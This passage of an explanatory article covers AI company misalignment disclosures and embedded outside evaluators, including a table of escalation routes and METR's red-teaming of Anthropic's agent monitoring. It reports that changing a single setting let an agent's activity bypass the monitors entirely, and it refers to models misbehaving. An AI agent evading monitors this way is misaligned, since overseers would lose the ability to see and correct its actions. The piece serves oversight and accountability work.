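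Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like these. OpenAI says the industry has no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it.

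OpenAI also cautioned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. The reports are not enough to judge how well the procedure works either, because outsiders would need to know how many cases staff flagged, how many OpenAI declined to publish, and how long each case took from the first flag. A case could meet a six-day target and still take much longer overall if the count starts only after a slow review has assigned it to a track.

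### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices could check whether it follows its own rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving them access to systems, staff and documents similar to what employees who assess risk have. The paper lists four options for what happens when evaluators find something serious. The failures at General Motors, Boeing and OpenAI suggest arguments for and against each.

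| Route for a serious finding | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route | Easy to arrange for a first trial | Nobody has to answer |
| A senior employee responsible for safety | Knows the systems and can act the same day | Works for executives who may want to protect a release date |
| The board or another oversight body | Can overrule those executives | Is further from daily work and may depend on managers for information |
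| A government body | Can have legal powers and doesn't profit from the release | May lack expertise; companies may show evaluators less |

Charnock and colleagues recommend combining the last three. A senior employee would be formally accountable for responding to findings, and serious or unresolved findings would go to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to a government if the company's own oversight had failed. This order gives the first chance to the people who can act fastest, and it gives them a reason to act because they know who will hear next if they don't. A time limit at each step would make it work better, since a manager can otherwise keep a finding "under review" indefinitely.

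Companies have so far granted narrower access. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring internal agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one where changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitors entirely. An evaluator who only read Anthropic's policies would probably have missed it.

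METR and Redwood spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, instead of the planned two. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both companies' chief executives later promised employee-like access, and Anthropic's chief executive promised to make it continuous. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous access because developers change their systems so often that a finding can soon be out of date. They compare it with nuclear power, where the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But NRC inspectors have a legal right to be there, while METR's access to AI companies has depended on the companies' consent. Illinois's SB 315 would give outside checks a stronger legal basis, since it requires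 large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

By October, Anthropic had announced an agreement that gives METR staff office space, hardware and access to internal tools. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except for categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. The instruction may encourage reporting, because employees no longer have to guess whether they may talk to an evaluator. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, has called for clear rules of this kind.

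Redactions, such as those OpenAI made after its later pilot with METR and Redwood, also limit what outsiders learn. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies remove only sensitive information and that evaluators tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Without these rules, readers can't tell whether a company has hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures may become a larger gap. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new designs could make models harder to understand and control, and both companies' monitoring depends on some way to see what a model is doing. An evaluator who can't ask about the design might notice that a monitor has begun to miss things but be unable to find out why.
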